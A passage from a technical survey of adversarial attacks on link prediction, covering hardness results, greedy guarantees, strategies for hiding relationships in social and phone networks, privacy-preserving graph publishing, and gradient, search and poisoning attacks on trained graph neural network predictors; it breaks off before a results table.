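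The other global score in the theory is commute time, the average number of steps a random walker takes to get from u to v and back. A short commute time suggests a link, so the attacker wants a long one. Commute time equals twice the number of edges in the network multiplied by the effective resistance between u and v, which is the electrical resistance between them if every edge is a one-ohm resistor. Ana and Dan are joined by two parallel branches of two ohms each, so the resistance is 1 ohm and the commute time is 2 × 6 × 1 = 12 steps. If Ana drops Ben, the resistance doubles and the commute time rises to 2 × 5 × 2 = 20. If Dan drops Finn instead, the resistance stays the same but there is one fewer edge, so the commute time falls to 10 and the hidden friendship looks more likely.

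For both scores, Zhou and colleagues set out to prove that finding the best attack is NP-hard even for a single target link. Among all connected networks on a given set of nodes, u and v are least similar when the network is a Hamiltonian path between them, a single line that starts at u, passes through every other node once and ends at v. If the budget leaves exactly enough edges for such a line, deciding whether the attacker can reach the lowest possible Katz score is equivalent to deciding whether the original network contains a Hamiltonian path from u to v.

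The last step reduces a standard NP-hard problem to this one, namely deciding whether a graph has a cycle that visits every node exactly once. Take any graph and pick a node w. Add a new node u joined only to w, and a new node v joined to all of w's original neighbours. A Hamiltonian path from u to v must go from u to w, visit every other original node, and reach v from one of w's neighbours. That neighbour has an edge to w, which closes the cycle. Conversely, given a cycle through every original node, removing one of its edges at w and attaching u and v to the ends gives such a path.

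The proof assumes that the attacker must keep the network connected, but the theorem doesn't state this condition. Without it, the attacker in this construction could delete the single edge between u and w, which would bring the Katz score to zero and make the commute time infinite. *Adversarial analysis of similarity-based sign prediction* (Godziszewski, Waniek and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar proof for networks whose edges record either friendship or hostility, and states the condition. The condition may suit an attacker who worries that a person with no visible ties would attract attention. An attacker without that worry can use a standard minimum-cut algorithm to check quickly whether k deletions are enough to separate the two people. Separating them is the best attack when it is possible, but the proof doesn't settle how hard the problem is otherwise.

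### What greedy deletion guarantees

An attacker who can't find the best set of deletions can still choose deletions greedily, and for Katz the greedy method has a guarantee. Deleting an edge destroys every route that uses it, and each route can be destroyed only once, so the more edges the attacker has already deleted, the fewer routes are left for the next deletion to destroy. With β = 0.1, deleting Ben–Dan from the full network lowers the Katz score for Ana and Dan by 0.0106. If Ana–Ben has already been deleted, deleting Ben–Dan lowers the score by only 0.0001, because the short route through Ben is gone and only a few long detours remain.

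A quantity with such diminishing returns is called submodular. Formally, let F(S) be the reduction in the score after the attacker deletes the set of edges S. F is submodular if, for any set S contained in a larger set T, and any edge e outside T,

F(S ∪ {e}) − F(S) ≥ F(T ∪ {e}) − F(T).

For such quantities, a classic theorem guarantees that k greedy steps achieve at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the largest reduction that any k deletions could achieve. Suppose the best k deletions would lower the score by R. Because returns diminish, their separate effects add up to at least R, so at least one of those deletions lowers the score by R/k or more on its own, and the first greedy step does at least as well. The same argument applies to the remaining gap, so each step closes at least 1/k of it. After k steps, the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)^k of its original size, which is always less than 1/e.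 Greedy deletion is therefore optimal for a budget of one and achieves at least 75% of the best reduction for a budget of two.

The guarantee applies to the reduction in similarity, not to the similarity that remains. If a set of links has a total Katz score of 1.00 and the best attack would leave 0.05, the greedy attack is guaranteed to reduce the score by at least 63% of 0.95, or about 0.60. It could therefore leave as much as 0.40, eight times the optimum. If the analyst flags anything above 0.20, the best attack would succeed and the greedy one could fail. The guarantee also assumes that the attacker may disconnect the network, so it doesn't apply directly to the restricted problem in the hardness proof.

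Effective resistance doesn't have diminishing returns. Ana's first deletion raises the resistance to Dan from 1 to 2, and her second cuts her off and makes it infinite. Zhou and colleagues therefore replaced the resistance with 1/k(u) + 1/k(v), an approximation that is accurate in some kinds of large network. For a single link or a whole group, this gives a simple strategy of using the entire budget on the target node with the fewest neighbours, but the strategy has no guarantee.

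Among local scores, the guarantee applies directly to common neighbours, whichever links the attacker targets. For the other local scores, deletions can also change the degrees in the formula. Zhou and colleagues handled this by fixing each denominator at a low value, as if the attacker had used the whole budget on that one term. This gives an upper bound on the total score, and they applied the greedy algorithm to that bound.

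They tested these methods on sets of 20 target links, in synthetic networks and in a Facebook network of 786 people and 12,291 friendships. Deleting a fairly small number of edges lowered the scores substantially. For the two local scores in the published results, resource allocation and Sørensen, the upper and lower bounds differed by at most 20% of the original total, so a perfect attack could have lowered the total by at most that much more. Deleting random edges of the target nodes worked poorly. But the experiments measured only the scores, and an analyst who ranks pairs might still find a link whose score has halved if the competing pairs score even lower.

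### Small budgets and few targets

The general hardness result treats all large problems alike, but real attackers may have only a few links to hide or a few deletions to spend. Dey and Medya (2020), in *Manipulating Node Similarity Measures in Networks*, asked whether either limit makes the problem easier. They set the individual scores aside and counted shared neighbours, since a pair's local score is zero exactly when it has none. They considered three goals for the attacker:

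| Goal | If few deletions are allowed | If there are few target pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Leave no target pair with a shared neighbour | tractable | tractable |
| Bring the total number of shared neighbours below a limit | hard | tractable |
| Bring the number for every target pair below a limit | hard | tractable |

"Tractable" here means that the running time increases steeply with the number of deletions or target pairs, but not with the size of the network. For the first goal, the time grows roughly as 1.27^k for k deletions, a factor of about 130 for 20 deletions and 32 billion for 100. The results for few target pairs are of more theoretical than practical interest, because they rely on an optimisation problem whose number of variables grows as ℓ·8^ℓ for ℓ pairs, or about ten billion for ten pairs.

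The algorithm for the first goal reverses the translation in the hardness proof. It represents each edge of the network as a node in a new graph and joins two of these nodes if their edges form a two-step route between a target pair. A set of deletions that breaks all such routes is a vertex cover of the new graph, so the attacker can use any established vertex cover algorithm.

This also yields a fast approximation. The attacker finds a target pair that still shares a neighbour, deletes both edges of that two-step route, and repeats until no such pair remains. Any successful attack must delete at least one edge of each of these routes, so this method makes at most twice as many deletions as necessary. Dey and Medya also show that no fast algorithm can guarantee a factor below two if the Unique Games Conjecture, an unproved assumption in complexity theory, is true.

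Dey and Medya proved that achieving the third goal is NP-complete even in sparse networks where no node has more than seven neighbours.

### Altering features instead of edges

A predictor may also compare people's attributes, such as age, address or opinions, in which case an attacker can hide a link by changing a profile. *Adversarial Link Prediction in Spatial Networks* (Godziszewski, Vorobeychik and Michalak, 2023) treats each person as a point whose coordinates are these attributes. The closer two points are, the more likely the predictor rates a link between them. It uses the observed edges to learn how likelihood depends on distance, but after that it needs only the attributes. The attacker may move at most k people, each by a distance of at most ε, and wants to reduce the likelihood of every target link to a given threshold or below.

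This problem is NP-hard even with only two features, again because of vertex cover. Each person can be pictured as a coin lying flat on a table, with some coins touching. The predictor reports a link whenever two centres are no more than one coin's width apart, and the target links are the touching pairs. Two touching coins are exactly at this limit, so shifting one slightly is enough to hide the link. If neither moves, the link stays visible, so the attacker has to move at least one coin of every touching pair. Most of the proof is showing that the chosen coins can all move at once without ending up too close to another coin.

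Godziszewski and colleagues find that hiding even a single target link optimally is NP-hard when each feature is either present or absent. The proof uses subset sum, the problem of picking numbers from a list that add up to a given total. This kind of difficulty arises only if features interact in the predictor. If the link's likelihood is a weighted sum of the features and every change counts equally toward the attacker's limit, the attacker can make the changes that lower the likelihood most.

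The paper's positive results warrant more caution. It states that convex programming, a family of efficient optimisation methods, solves the problem if the likelihood function is convex and the attacker has already chosen which people to move. But the algorithm treats the target links one at a time. Someone in two target links may have to move north to get away from one person and south to get away from another, and solving the two problems separately doesn't resolve that conflict.

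### Why hardness does not make networks safe

These theorems may offer investigators only limited reassurance. Dey and Medya call the NP-completeness of the attack fortunate, and Godziszewski and colleagues write in their 2024 paper that hardness results demonstrate "a certain degree of safety", but they also present heuristics that work well in their tests.

NP-hardness means that no known algorithm is fast on every possible network, but one could still be fast on nearly all real networks. The networks in the proofs are artificial, such as one in which everybody knows the same person and no two people share any other acquaintance. The theorems also concern the best attack, while an attacker only needs one that brings the link's score below the analyst's threshold. The most ordinary goal, hiding one relationship from a predictor that uses a local score, presents no computational obstacle.

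Experiments by Dey and Medya support this reading. They ran their exact algorithm for removing all shared neighbours on four real networks. In a social network of about 2,400 users and 16,600 friendships, it hid 70 target pairs with 20 deletions, and in a road network it hid 600 pairs with seven. The greedy method came close to the optimum in these tests but took longer. Hiding a link usually takes more deletions than these results suggest, because Dey and Medya picked the target pairs at random, and most random pairs in a large network already share no neighbours. Two people with a real relationship to hide may share dozens and would need more deletions, but choosing those deletions is no harder as long as theirs is the only link they want to hide.

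Hardness can also be a problem for the defender. A robustness certificate guarantees that no attack with k deletions can hide a given set of links. To provide one, an analyst has to rule out the best attack, which may be as hard as finding it. For one link and a simple score, the guarantee is easy to compute. If the analyst flags pairs with at least three shared neighbours, a pair with ten stays flagged after any seven deletions, but eight deletions can hide it.

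## Simulations: people hiding relationships in real networks

A person who wants to hide a relationship has to plan the changes from the part of the network they can see. In *How to Hide One's Relationships from Link Prediction Algorithms*, Waniek, Zhou and colleagues (2019) proposed two rules of thumb for doing this and tested them by simulation. They took records of real networks and treated a few known relationships as secret. A program, rather than the people in the networks, then changed the records as a member might, and the researchers measured how exposed the secret relationships still were.

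### The seeker and the evader

In these simulations, the seeker ranks all unlinked pairs by score and suspects that the top-ranked pairs have a relationship. The evader is a member of the network who has some undeclared relationships and may add or remove a few of their own ties. An undeclared relationship becomes better hidden if its score falls or if other pairs overtake it in the ranking.

Waniek and colleagues measured exposure with the AUC, treating the secret relationships as the missing links, and with average precision, which depends mostly on the top of the ranking. Average precision equals 1 if the secret relationships fill the top places and approaches 0 if they are far down.

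Finding the evader's best changes is NP-complete for all nine local scores, under either measure. Lowering one pair's score by deleting ties is easy, but lowering its rank is hard even for a single hidden relationship if the evader can also add ties. The 2018 preprint *Attack Tolerance of Link Prediction Algorithms* proves this using an evader who can only add ties. Each new tie can raise three rival pairs in the ranking, and it is hard to find a few ties that together raise all the rivals.

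### Removing closed triads

Three people who all know each other form a closed triad. If Ana and Dan are secretly friends, they form one closed triad with Ben and another with Cleo, although the seeker sees only two sides of each. The first rule of thumb, closed-triad removal, breaks up these triads:

1. For each tie the evader could cut, count the closed triads that contain both this tie and a secret relationship.
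2. Cut the tie with the highest count.
3. Update the counts and repeat until the budget runs out or no such triads remain.

Suppose Ana also wants to hide a friendship with Eve. Ana's tie to Cleo belongs to two such triads, one with Dan and one with Eve, while the tie to Ben belongs to only one. So Ana drops Cleo, which leaves one friend in common with Dan and none with Eve. Waniek and colleagues proved that cutting a tie this way never raises any of the nine scores for a secret pair whose triad it breaks. But the rule doesn't take degrees into account, so if Ana is hiding only the friendship with Dan, it ranks Ben and Cleo equally, even though dropping Ben works better under resource allocation.

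### Creating open triads

The other rule adds ties to create open triads, in which two people share a friend but have no recorded tie to each other. When the evader makes a new friend, each of them gains a shared friend with the other's existing friends, and those pairs move up the seeker's ranking. The rule picks the new tie that creates the most open triads, excluding any tie that would give a secret pair another friend in common.

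Suppose again that Ana wants to hide only her relationship with Dan. Finn is a friend of Dan's, so the rule excludes Finn, and Ana befriends Eve instead. This gives Ben and Eve a friend in common. Because Ana now has more friends, her Jaccard score with Dan falls from 0.67 to 0.50, and the pair drops from joint first to joint second. Under common neighbours, though, the pair still scores 2 and stays joint first.

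A new tie requires the other person's consent. Waniek and colleagues cite an estimate that 55% of Facebook users accept friend requests from complete strangers, but their tests let evaders add only friends of friends, who seem more likely to accept.

### Five changes in a telephone network

The largest test used 829,725 phone calls between 248,763 customers of a European telephone company. For each score, Waniek and colleagues picked ten evaders at random from the customers with at least nine contacts. They drew five sets of three contacts to hide for each evader, which made 50 runs, and allowed five changes per run. Removing ties was far more effective than adding them, which had a negligible effect. Alternating between the two rules brought no extra benefit.

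The preprint describes an earlier test on the same network, which tried to hide one relationship at a time using ten changes. The relationships were chosen from the 1,000 that each score ranked highest. Removing ties helped hide even these very exposed relationships by both measures. Adding ties had some effect on average precision but none on AUC.

The size of the network, which contains about 31 billion pairs of people, helps explain this. If an evader with ten contacts befriends someone with ten contacts, at most 20 pairs gain a shared contact, so five new ties raise the scores of at most about a hundred pairs. That is too few to noticeably affect the AUC, which compares the hidden relationship with all unlinked pairs. Adding ties did help in much smaller networks, but removing them still worked better.

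Choosing which ties to remove is also much faster than choosing which to add. In synthetic networks of 100,000 people, with 100 relationships to hide and 400 changes allowed, a program took less than a millisecond to choose the removals and almost three hours to choose the additions.

Waniek and colleagues tested the effects of network size and density by generating networks of 200 to 800 people with average degrees from 4 to 10. Hiding relationships from the scores was harder in larger networks and easier in denser ones. The researchers find this alarming because social platforms are very large and sparse. But extrapolating from 800 people to a platform with millions is risky, and removal still worked in the telephone network, where the average customer had fewer than seven contacts.

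The preprint also applies closed-triad removal to a network of 36 people around the September 11 attacks. In this network, avoiding two contacts would have lowered the ranking of Mohamed Atta's links to two of the other hijacker-pilots.

### Random and deliberate changes

Any change to an evader's ties might confuse the seeker, so Waniek and colleagues also tested random changes, drawn from the same options available to their rules. Deliberate changes hid relationships much better, especially when the evader was removing ties. In many cases, random changes left the secrets more exposed than before. With scores such as Jaccard, this can happen when the evader drops a friend who isn't shared, as when Dan drops Finn.

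People who rely on intuition may do little better than chance. Waniek, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *Human intuition as a defense against attribute inference*, showed online participants a network of 15 people and told them which link to hide. The participants chose three changes from a list of eight, half of which had a large effect on link prediction and half a small one. On average they did about as well as random choice, and clearly worse than an algorithm. They had no training, and the network showed strangers rather than their own friends. Still, the result suggests that users who are told about the risk also need a rule to follow.

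Deliberate choice matters just as much to an attacker who wants to spoil a predictor's results as a whole. Wang, Li and Pu (2018), in *Robustness of link prediction under network attacks*, deleted links from six real networks in several ways and measured the precision of the Adamic–Adar score, meaning the share of its top guesses that were real missing links. For three of the networks they report the percentage of links an attacker must delete to halve the precision:

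| Links deleted | Jazz musicians | Metabolism of a worm | US air network |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | over 10 | over 10 | over 10 |
| On the most shortest paths | over 10 | over 10 | over 10 |
| Between high-degree nodes | over 10 | 5.4 | 7.5 |
| Between the most similar nodes | 6.2 | 4.4–4.9 | 5.2–5.6 |
| Chosen by simulated annealing | 5.1 | 2.5 | 5.2 |

Simulated annealing starts with a random set of links to delete and repeatedly swaps one of them for another link. It keeps every swap that lowers the precision and, at first, some that don't, which makes it less likely to get stuck on a mediocre set. In the metabolic network, it halved the precision by deleting about 50 of 2,025 links. This is closer to a worst case than to a realistic attack, since the attacker can delete any link in the network and needs to know which links are missing to measure the precision.

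Deleting the links that lie on the most shortest paths sometimes harmed link prediction less than deleting links at random. Such links often connect communities and can be vital for holding the network together. But their ends tend to have no neighbours in common, so they contribute little to the shared-neighbour scores used to predict other links.

Wang and colleagues also found that resource allocation, the most accurate of five scores, lost the largest share of its precision. In the air network it lost an average of 15.7%, compared with 7.9% for common neighbours. They made this comparison only with random deletions, so it doesn't show which score best withstands a deliberate attack. A score that starts out more accurate can also lose a larger share of its precision and still be more precise than the others.

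### Social costs and seekers who adapt

The budget in these simulations counts every dropped contact as one change, so losing a sister counts the same as losing a plumber. Zhou and colleagues note that deleting links is burdensome because people usually need to communicate. Closed-triad removal may be especially hard on the evader, since it targets people whom the evader and the secret partner both know. In the telephone test, an evader with nine contacts who hid three and dropped five had one visible contact left. Waniek and colleagues set the minimum at nine contacts so that every evader would keep at least one visible contact, but they didn't measure how much the lost contacts mattered to the evaders.

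It is easy to find out who the secret partner's friends are on a platform that displays mutual friends, but harder for an evader who is hiding the relationship without the partner's help.

The simulated seeker computes a score on the altered graph without accounting for possible tampering. Waniek and colleagues point out that a real seeker may keep a history of the network and restore the deleted ties. The evader would then have to avoid creating the revealing ties at all, for example by never making a phone call, which requires knowing in advance which relationships will need hiding.

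A seeker can also prepare for evasion by checking some ties through repeated interviews or surveillance. In their follow-up study, Zhou and colleagues simulated an analyst trying to predict the links among ten well-connected people in a synthetic network of 500. When the analyst used common neighbours to make the predictions, verifying about 2% of the relevant pairs prevented almost 60% of the damage from the attack, and verifying 10% prevented around 80%. The pairs had to be chosen carefully, since verifying even 20% of them at random had almost no effect. "Damage" here means the added error across all the links the analyst was trying to predict, so these figures don't measure how often the analyst discovered what the attacker was hiding.

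Finally, the simulations treat a random sample of each evader's contacts as secret, which is probably unrealistic. *Missing Links in Public Email and Covert Networks* (2026) notes that high-risk members of covert networks avoid channels that others can observe. Two people who are already careful may share few visible contacts, which would give the seeker less evidence of their relationship and leave the evader fewer links to remove.

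### Publishing a graph without its secrets

The organisation that holds the data can alter the graph before releasing it, rather than leaving each user to hide alone. Older anonymisation methods mostly try to stop readers from recognising people or recovering the original links. For example, k-degree anonymity edits the graph until every node has the same degree as at least k − 1 others. *Learning-based Privacy-Preserving Graph Publishing Against Sensitive Link Inference Attacks* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) addresses the threat from link prediction directly. It considers a platform that publishes its visible friendships and leaves out those that users have marked as private. Leaving them out is weak protection on its own, because pairs with a hidden link still tend to be closer together than pairs with no link. In the citation network Cora, the average distances were 3.2 and 7.0 steps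 respectively.

Their method pits a simulated attacker against a program that edits the graph:

1. A surrogate attacker, built on a GNN, learns to distinguish links from non-links in the current graph. It then estimates the probability p that each private link exists.
2. The editing program treats the cells of the adjacency matrix as adjustable numbers between 0 and 1. It shifts them slightly to reduce P + α·‖A − A′‖², where A is the original matrix and A′ the edited one.
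3. After a number of edits, the surrogate starts again from scratch on the edited graph, and the process repeats.
4. At the end, a random draw turns each number into an edge or a non-edge. A cell with the value 0.8 becomes an edge with a probability of 80%.

In the second step, P is the average of −log(1 − p) over the private links, which is large when the surrogate assigns them high probabilities. The other term is the sum of the squared changes to the matrix, weighted by α. A small α gives more privacy but a less faithful graph. The surrogate has to start from scratch because it would otherwise retain information from the original graph, which a real attacker never sees.

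Wu and colleagues hid 10% of the links in each of six networks and tried eight attacks on the edited graphs, including shared-neighbour scores, random-walk embeddings and GNNs. On Cora, most attacks fell to an AUC of about 0.5, no better than guessing. A model trained on the same edited graph could still predict ordinary missing links with an AUC of 0.81. Kipf and Welling's model reached 0.91 on the unedited Cora network in a similar but not identical test, which gives a rough indication of how much the edits reduced accuracy.

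The best kind of editing depends on what the recipients want to do with the graph, which the publisher often doesn't know. For link prediction, both deleting links and adding false ones gave the best balance of privacy and usefulness on all six networks. For classifying nodes, deletions alone were better on more of the networks, probably because false links harm classification more.

An attacker may use a different predictor from the one the publisher prepared for. Wu and colleagues tested this on Cora with three ways of scoring a pair of embeddings: cosine similarity, the inner product and a small neural network. Protection was only slightly weaker when the publisher and the attacker used different scoring methods. This test is narrow because only the last stage of the model changes. The eight attacks are a broader test because several of them don't use a GNN. But none of the eight is designed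 to undo the edits, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their surrogate may not represent every adversary.

They also give a theorem that limits the success of any attack. It bounds the probability that the attacker fails to recover the exact set of private links, so an attacker who found all but one would count as a failure. The proof that editing strengthens this bound relies on assumptions about how much information the embeddings carry.

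The method changes only the links, not the nodes' features. In Cora, papers with a hidden link between them had an average feature similarity of 0.011, against 0.003 for unlinked papers. This difference remains in the published data and can help reveal the hidden links. Because the method minimises the average risk, some people's private links may stay easy to infer.

*Efficient and Privacy-Preserved Link Prediction via Condensed Graphs* (2025) proposes releasing a tiny synthetic graph in place of an edited original. It keeps the information needed for link prediction and takes much less storage. The synthetic graph too can reveal private links unless its designers guard against this, because a graph that helps predict links in the original network may also help predict those its members wanted to hide.

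## Laboratory experiments on trained link predictors

If a platform predicts links by counting shared neighbours, Ana can tell from the formula which friendships to drop. This is harder with a trained predictor, because its score for one pair depends on thousands of learned weights. To find out whether attackers can still choose effective changes, researchers train a predictor on a public dataset, alter the graph and count how many predictions they can overturn.

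### Following the gradient

Many of these attacks use the same calculus as training. During training, a program calculates how the error would change if each weight changed slightly, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error. An attacker can instead keep the weights fixed and calculate how one prediction would change if each cell of the adjacency matrix changed slightly. Together, these rates of change form the gradient.

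Chen, Shi and colleagues (2018), in *Link Prediction Adversarial Attack*, used this idea in an early attack on Kipf and Welling's graph auto-encoder. To hide the link between two nodes, their program works as follows:

1. Run the auto-encoder on the current graph and take the inner product of the two nodes' vectors as their score.
2. Differentiate the score with respect to each cell of the adjacency matrix, and average the two cells that belong to the same edge.
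3. Find the change that should lower the score most. This means deleting an existing edge with a positive derivative or adding a missing one with a negative derivative.
4. Make that change and start again, until the model no longer predicts the link or the budget runs out.

To create a false link, the program reverses the signs in step 3.

The simplest possible encoder uses each node's row of the adjacency matrix as its vector. The inner product of Ana's and Dan's rows is then the number of friends they share, which is 2. The derivative for an edge between Ana and another person is 1 if that person is a friend of Dan's and 0 otherwise, so it is 1 for Ana–Ben, Ana–Cleo and Ana–Finn, and 0 for Ana–Eve. Likewise, it is 1 for Ben–Dan and Cleo–Dan. Ana and Finn aren't friends, so the program can't delete that edge and has to choose among the other four. These deletions are also optimal against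 the common-neighbours score. If the attacker wanted to create a link between Ana and Dan, the program would add Ana–Finn.

This example also shows why the program recalculates the gradient after each change. Before the attack, all four deletions look equally good. An attacker who picked two at once might cut Ana–Ben and Ben–Dan, two halves of the same route, and the score would fall only to 1. If the attacker cuts Ana–Ben and then recalculates, the derivative for Ben–Dan is 0, so the attacker next cuts one of Cleo's edges and the score falls to 0.

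A gradient can misjudge the effect of adding or removing an edge because it describes only tiny changes. In the toy GNN that averages neighbours' vectors, suppose each friendship has an adjustable weight in Ana's average. The derivative of Ana and Dan's score is then 0.5 for Ana–Cleo and −0.5 for Ana–Ben. The signs are right, since dropping Cleo lowers the score and dropping Ben raises it. But the estimate from the gradient is that dropping Cleo would lower the score from 5 to 4.5, when it actually falls to 4. In a large graph, such errors can make the attacker choose the wrong edge.

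Chen and colleagues tested the attack on three networks. They set the budget for each target link to the number of other links at its two ends, and also tried two weaker versions of the attack:

| | Network scientists | Yeast proteins | Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 1,461 | 2,375 | 4,039 |
| Links | 2,472 | 11,693 | 88,234 |
| Average budget | 10 | 59 | 190 |
| Success, full attack | 56% | 70% | 53% |
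| Success, gradient computed only once | 25% | 37% | 15% |
| Success, changes at one end only | 24% | 32% | 23% |

Random changes never succeeded. The full attack did much better, but its budget was large enough to delete every other link of both nodes, so its failures are more surprising than its successes. It probably failed in those cases because the nodes had no features, so the auto-encoder learned a separate set of weights for each node from the original graph. Deleting a node's links afterwards doesn't erase what those weights encode.

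Chen and colleagues describe the auto-encoder as easily fooled by changing only a few links. In the co-authorship network, the attack overturned 68% of the predictions with at most three changes when the target link had only two or three other links at its ends, but less than 10% when it had more than 30. On the Facebook network, however, three changes were never enough, and the attack needed 135 on average, counting each failed attack as using the full budget.

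They also write that attacks restricted to one end of the target link outperform unrestricted ones. In the co-authorship network, this held for DeepWalk and node2vec, two methods that learn embeddings from random walks, but the table shows the opposite for the auto-encoder. The restricted version matters because it matches what an attacker who controls a single account could do.

The method also needs a derivative for every pair of nodes. The Facebook network's adjacency matrix has 16 million cells, and the matrix for a platform with a million users would have a trillion. Chen and colleagues identify memory as the obstacle to attacking larger networks.

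### Attacks that search instead

Some predictors, such as SEAL, don't have a usable gradient. SEAL extracts the small subgraph around a pair of nodes, labels each node in it by its position relative to the pair, and uses a GNN to classify the subgraph as "link" or "no link". Adding or deleting one edge can change many labels at once, and the derivative for a single entry of the adjacency matrix doesn't capture this. Lin, Ji and Li (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Link Prediction Algorithms Based on Graph Neural Networks*, therefore tried each permitted change, kept the one that affected the prediction most, and repeated the process.

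Lin and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew the whole graph and the trained model. The attacker could make at most as many changes as the sum of the two target nodes' degrees. It couldn't change the edge between the targets, and every change had to pass the strict degree-distribution test of Zügner and colleagues. For each network, Lin and colleagues picked 20 pairs that SEAL had classified correctly, half of them linked and half not, and averaged the results over five runs. In a second experiment, the attacker controlled only a random quarter of the nodes, and every changed edge had to touch one of them.

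| Network | Nodes | Links | Success, all nodes | Success, a quarter of nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US air network | 332 | 2,126 | 96.3% | 66.3% |
| Network scientists | 1,589 | 2,742 | 100% | 97.5% |
| Worm neurons | 297 | 2,148 | 87.5% | 72.5% |
| Political blogs | 1,222 | 16,714 | 82.5% | 69.9% |

Well-connected targets were again harder to attack, even though the attacker had a larger budget for them. In the air network, an attacker with a quarter of the nodes overturned 91% of predictions for pairs with a combined degree below 30, but only 44% for pairs with a combined degree of 90 or more.

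A faster version considers only changes that remove shared neighbours to hide a link, or add them to create one, counting nodes up to two steps away as neighbours. It succeeded in 78–98% of cases and was up to about ten times faster. An attacker can therefore usually succeed against SEAL with the same reasoning that works against simple scores.

Lin and colleagues could search this way because they could run the model themselves. An attacker who can only query someone else's model can learn from its outputs which changes work. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Black-Box Evasion Attacks to Link Prediction in Dynamic Graphs*, did this with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns to favour those that earn a reward. The model they attacked takes ten successive snapshots of a network and predicts the links in the next one.

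At each step, the attacking program deletes an edge between two popular nodes and adds one between two nodes with few links, so the number of edges stays the same. It then queries the model. If the model makes more wrong predictions than before, the program's reward is the drop in the model's F1 score, which combines the share of predicted links that are real with the share of real links that the model finds. Otherwise, the program receives a penalty.

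Fan and colleagues allowed changes to 2% of the edges in each snapshot:

| Network | Nodes | F1, no attack | F1, random changes | F1, learned attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contacts between wireless devices | 274 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Conference attendees | 113 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Voles caught in the same traps | about 1,500 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

The random changes in the table also delete edges between popular nodes and add edges between unpopular ones. In the vole network, they account for half the damage, which means much of the model's weakness there is general sensitivity to noise. Each figure is an average over only five test sequences.

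This attacker doesn't need the model's parameters, but it has to query the model after every trial change and know the true next snapshot in order to count wrong predictions. It must also be able to edit edges throughout the network's recorded history, which few outsiders could do.

### Poisoning a model that will retrain

The attacks described so far are all evasion attacks. In *Adversarial Attacks on Node Embeddings via Graph Poisoning*, Bojchevski and Günnemann (2018) instead poisoned the graph from which DeepWalk learns its embeddings. DeepWalk takes many random walks through the graph and gives similar vectors to nodes that often appear close together on a walk.

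Two obstacles make such an attack hard to plan. Retraining DeepWalk for every possible change would take far too long, and a gradient can't pass through the random choices made on the walks. Bojchevski and Günnemann avoided both with an earlier result. Under certain assumptions, DeepWalk's vectors are the best compressed version of a matrix that anyone can compute directly from the graph. The smallest error that retraining can achieve is then

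L = √(σ²_{K+1} + σ²_{K+2} + …),

where K is the length of the vectors and σ₁, σ₂, … are the matrix's singular values in descending order. Each singular value measures how much of the matrix one dimension can capture. Vectors of length K capture the first K, and L measures what is lost. The attacker looks for changes that make L as large as possible, and no longer has to simulate the training.

The next step is to estimate quickly how one changed edge affects L. Let D be a table with the nodes' degrees on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and let λ and the vector u satisfy Au = λDu, with u scaled in a standard way. Adding an edge between nodes i and j changes λ by approximately

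2uᵢuⱼ − λ(uᵢ² + uⱼ²),

and deleting one changes it by the same amount with the opposite sign. From the new values of λ, the attacker can estimate the singular values and hence L. On the citation network Cora, these estimates had a correlation of 0.90 with the actual loss across 20,000 possible changes. Estimates from a gradient had a correlation of only 0.11, which shows how poorly a gradient can predict the effect of a whole edge.

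For link prediction, Bojchevski and Günnemann also estimated how each change would alter the vectors of particular nodes. They targeted 10% of Cora's edges and three times as many unlinked pairs, and tried to make DeepWalk confuse the two groups. The attacker could not change the target pairs. After retraining, performance on the targets fell by almost 10%, and deleting edges did more damage than adding them. The attack changed about 12.5% of the edges, or roughly 1,000, which is more than one change per targeted link. It outperformed the simpler methods tested, but did much less damage than the success rates for single links might suggest.

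Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Meta-Learning-based Poisoning Attacks for Graph Link Prediction*, returned to single targets. They attacked the variational version of Kipf and Welling's auto-encoder, which gives each node a probability distribution over possible vectors instead of one fixed vector. The attacker trains a surrogate of the same type and records the error on the target pair after every round of training, then adds up these errors and differentiates the total with respect to the adjacency matrix. This gives a meta-gradient, which reflects the whole course of training instead of only the finished model, as an ordinary gradient would. The attacker then makes the changes with the largest meta-gradients, and the real model trains on the altered graph.

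Li and colleagues tested their attack on three citation networks, with budgets of 1%, 2.5% and 5% of all links. The table gives the range of success rates across all networks and budgets:

| Attack | Hiding a link | Creating a link |
|---|---|---|
| Random rewiring | 10–15% | 15–20% |
| Gradient attack of Chen and colleagues | 25–35% | 45–60% |
| Meta-gradient attack | 40–50% | 90–100% |

Creating a false link was clearly easier than hiding a real one for all the attacks they compared. They state the reverse in one sentence of their discussion, but that contradicts both their results and their conclusion. Each success rate comes from 20 attempts, so small differences between attacks mean little, but the gap between 50% and 90% is too large to be luck.

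Li and colleagues explain the gap by comparing it to social life, where making a connection is easier than breaking one, but this doesn't explain why a model would behave that way. A simpler explanation is that an attacker can delete only the links that exist but can keep adding new ones. The model may also still predict a real link from the papers' word lists, which the attacker can't change, after the links around it have been deleted.

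The budget makes adding links especially effective. In Cora, a budget of 1% of all links allows 54 changes for a single target, while the average paper has about four links. The published algorithm also has no rule against adding the target link itself to the training graph. If this happened in some of the tests, high success rates for creating links would be unsurprising. Lin and colleagues, like Bojchevski and Günnemann, explicitly prohibit adding the target link.

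### Getting an account recommended

A user of a social network may want to appear among the accounts that the platform suggests to an influencer, since being followed by one can bring status and advertising income. The user can't edit the influencer's connections but can open fake accounts and decide whom they follow. Trappolini, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Vicious Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, designed an attack called SAVAGE for this situation. It tries to succeed with as few fake accounts as possible, whereas earlier attacks usually spent their whole budget. It minimises

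−log p + β · (edges changed) + γ · (fake accounts used),

where p is the predicted probability that the victim will follow the attacker, and β and γ set the price of each edge and each account. During the search, the program treats each possible edge change as a number between −1 and 1. Afterwards it adds the edges with values of at least 0.5 and removes those with values of −0.5 or less.

The attacker knows the trained GNN completely, and the model stays fixed. The attacker and the victim start more than two steps apart, so the changes don't affect the victim's vector. They can only move the attacker's vector towards one that the model scores as a likely follow for the victim.

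Trappolini and colleagues tested 20 pairs of attacker and victim on each network, and compared SAVAGE with an adapted version of the gradient attack of Chen and colleagues:

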